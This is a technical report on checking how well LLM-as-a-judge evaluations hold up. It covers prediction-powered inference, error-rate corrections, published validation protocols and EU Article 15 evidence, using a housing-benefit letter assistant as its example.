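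A better judge would reverse this result. Feng and colleagues map the combinations of error rates for which their test is more powerful than one that uses human labels alone. They concede that the more general method below is usually even more powerful, but they prefer their own because it shows how a judge errs, which helps in choosing a judge.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of expert labels with a large set of machine predictions. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, prove that its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that makes the predictions. In the benefits case, the provider takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled letters and adds the average gap between the caseworkers and the judge on the labelled ones:

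accuracy = judge's rate (unlabelled) + [caseworkers' rate − judge's rate] (labelled)

On the 460 labelled letters, the caseworkers' pass rate is 87.0% and the judge's is 92.2%. The estimate is therefore 92.0% + (87.0% − 92.2%), or 86.8%. The provider doesn't have to estimate sensitivity or specificity. The method also works for quantities other than pass rates, such as the average or median underpayment if the judge estimated how many euros each tenant was underpaid.

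With a weak judge, this simple version can be less precise than the labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduces a weight, λ (lambda), for the machine's predictions:

accuracy = caseworkers' rate (labelled) + λ × [judge's rate (unlabelled) − judge's rate (labelled)]

At λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and at λ = 1 the formula is the simple version. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased, and that a well-chosen λ makes its variance no larger than that of an estimate from the experts' labels alone. The best λ gets smaller as J falls, so using it keeps a useless judge from making the estimate worse.

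The benefit can be expressed as the number of decisions by caseworkers that would give the same precision. With 460 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled letters, and an accuracy of 87%, the figures are:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | The 460 decisions are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence score | 0.941 | 0.065 | 0.006 | 460 |
| Judge of correctness | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.37 | about 560 |
| Better judge of correctness | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 | about 1,060 |

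The judge of correctness saves the caseworkers about 100 decisions, or 50 hours at half an hour each. The coherence score saves them nothing.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods for pass/fail verdicts. It proves that in large samples even the simple version of prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction, and that the weighted version reaches the best precision possible. The proofs assume that the experts label a random sample of the outputs. If caseworkers chose the 460 applications that looked easiest, the result would not hold.

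### When the corrections fail

The methods respond differently when new cases differ from the labelled ones. Suppose the assistant's accuracy falls to 75%, and the provider reuses its old labels:

| What changed | Judge's pass rate | Rogan–Gladen estimate | Simple prediction-powered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder applications, same judge error rates | 87.8% | 75% | 83% |
| Blurred payslips, specificity falls from 0.40 to 0.20 | 92.8% | 89% | 88% |

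In the first row, the Rogan–Gladen estimate is right because the formula does not depend on how many letters were correct before. Lee and colleagues regard this as its main advantage, since companies often label one set of outputs and keep reusing it. In the second row, the judge misreads the same digits as the assistant, and both estimates are more than ten points too high. The provider needs new labels for blurred payslips and for any other condition in its robustness tests.

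Updating the assistant can cause the same problem. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines this with two models that answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw pass rates from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both pass rates with one shared set of error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

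Weighted prediction-powered inference, with separate labels for each model, put Gemma ahead by 14.9 points, but its interval narrowly missed the true value. In mathematics, where the judge was better and the two models were nearly tied, the same method gave an interval that contained the true difference. Both models are small, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about leading systems. The benefits provider should still not assume that error rates measured on one version of the assistant apply to the next.

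Neither method can correct faulty labels. If the caseworkers overlook the exception for carers and mark 20 of the 460 letters as right when they are wrong, the true accuracy on the sample is 380/460, or 83%, but every calculation starts from 87%. More labels from the same caseworkers would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. Besides using blind, independent labels, the provider could ask specialists in benefit law to decide a subset of the letters again.

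### Published protocols

Several groups have published advice on validating judge models. Norman and colleagues derived a "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" of five steps from their audit of 21 judges:

1. Report Cohen's kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, as the main figure for agreement.
2. Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Run the judge at least three times on the same items, with randomness turned down and stored answers disabled.
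4. Test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
5. If its test–retest reliability is above 0.95, check that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable.

A developer could complete these steps quickly because the benchmarks already exist. The fourth step would have helped the provider avoid a judge that is good at predicting preferences but bad at recognising right answers. But the second and fifth steps don't apply to a judge that reads one letter at a time, and no public benchmark in the protocol contains housing benefit decisions. A provider could complete every applicable step with a strong model and then ask that model to grade coherence.

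*LLJ Cards* (September 2026) starts with the purpose of the evaluation. It consists of 45 questions on five cards, which cover context, evaluation criteria, prototyping, the final pipeline and the evaluation of the judge. The questions include "What do the criteria miss?" and one about the harm that incorrect results could cause. To answer the first honestly, the benefits provider would have to write that its criteria do not cover whether the decision is right.

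The cards also call for a pilot study that includes both random and difficult cases. The provider would have to analyse the two groups separately, because the judge's error rates on difficult cases would distort the correction for ordinary ones. *LLJ Cards* sets no pass mark, since it treats "good enough" as dependent on the task, but it does call for developers to state when and why they stopped refining the judge.

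The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, gives similar advice in its *Best Practice* of July 2026. *Best Practice* tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they choose a test, and to validate automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. It suggests prediction-powered inference as one way to make judge models more reliable. It also advises evaluators to justify using automated grading, because automation favours qualities that a machine can easily score. A coherence score might come to stand in for accuracy in much this way.

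The network's document mainly covers tests of what general models can do. It excludes the interpretation of results, which is the step where the benefits provider goes wrong.

Fiedler's checklist is closest to what an assessor of the benefits file would need. It includes the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, the source of the labels, and which kinds of random variation the intervals cover. If these figures are poor, the developer should weaken the claim instead of looking for an estimator that gives a more favorable result.

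| | Norman and colleagues | *LLJ Cards* | International Network | Fiedler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define the quality being measured | no | yes | yes | yes, as the quantity to estimate |
| Source of the human labels | public benchmarks | developer explains its choice | representative sample | preferably the system under test |
| Separate error rates for right and wrong outputs | no | optional | optional | yes |
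| Minimum standard for the judge | only for position bias | none | none | none |

The benefits provider could use *LLJ Cards* to decide what to measure and Fiedler's checklist to report it. FINOS already recommends that financial companies examine the judge's confusion matrix, the table of right and wrong verdicts used to calculate both error rates.

### A judge that nearly matches people

Some current automated judges agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) graded 18 language models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The items cover four large-scale risks named in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including help with cyberattacks and the manipulation of people. Where a benchmark had no fixed answer or scoring rule, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude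 Sonnet 4.5 each graded the responses using the benchmark's rubric.

Two people then graded a random sample of responses without seeing the judges' scores. The agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was:

| Risk | People and GPT | People and Claude | Two people | Responses graded by both people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 15 |
| Cyberattacks | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 25 |
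| Loss of control | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 50 |
| All | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 95 |

This is much better evidence than anything in the benefits provider's file. The human raters were blind and the models are recent. The evidence suggests that a good judge can apply a clear rubric nearly as consistently as a person, which supports the scoring inference in Kane's chain.

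Some of the results behind the averages are weak. On manipulation, where the sample was largest, both judges agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. The perfect result for loss of control is based on five responses, or four for Claude. Claude also refused to grade 12 of the sampled responses, so its perfect kappa in the first row is based on only five responses.

A sample of this size would be too small for the benefits provider. If 13% of its letters were wrong, 95 random letters would include about 12 wrong ones. A judge that caught five of them would have a specificity of 42%, with a confidence interval from about 19% to 68%. Another limitation is that the study tested whether judges recognise harmful behaviour, not whether they can apply an income limit.

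Emmerson and colleagues write that the dashboard showing their scores is not intended "to certify models or providers as safe or compliant". Of the 21 people they asked to try it, 20 felt they understood what the score meant, but only 10 felt they understood what it did not represent.

### From readable letters to Article 15

The filed evidence also has to be traceable. In a review at BNP Paribas, a French bank, someone asked which tests had produced a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI. Answering meant searching a 209-line log for the ten relevant responses. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard built partly to solve this problem. The dashboard links every score to the tests and responses behind it, and every exported document to the run that produced it. The benefits provider should likewise record the versions of the assistant, the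 judge, the rubric and the regulations, and keep each letter with its grade and the caseworkers' decision.

VERA uses the COMPL-AI benchmarks and sorts its scores into bands with limits at 0.40 and 0.70. Quériaux and colleagues call these limits policy choices, and describe the scores as technical proxies "rather than legal conclusions about conformity". A provider that claims conformity needs evidence for every earlier step, as well as reasons why the measured performance is good enough:

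| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The letters read well | Blind grades from editors on a random sample, and reruns of the judge |
| The letters are complete | A checklist or reference letters by caseworkers that include the exceptions, and a check that the judge applies them |
| Coherent letters are more likely to be right | Pass rates for right and wrong letters from this assistant, with a J clearly above zero |
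| A stated share of the test letters is accurate | Blind decisions by caseworkers on a random sample, alone or combined with a validated judge of correctness, with a confidence interval |
| The assistant is as accurate in use | Applications that represent those the authority receives, results for each group of applicants, and new tests when the assistant or the rules change |
| The assistant is robust | Accuracy on the same applications with blurred scans, missing records and other foreseeable faults, and labels that show the judge still works under each condition |
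| The system meets Article 15 | All the evidence for accuracy and robustness, thresholds justified and set before testing, separate evidence on cybersecurity and on any feedback loops, and a legal assessment of whether the levels are appropriate for deciding housing benefit |
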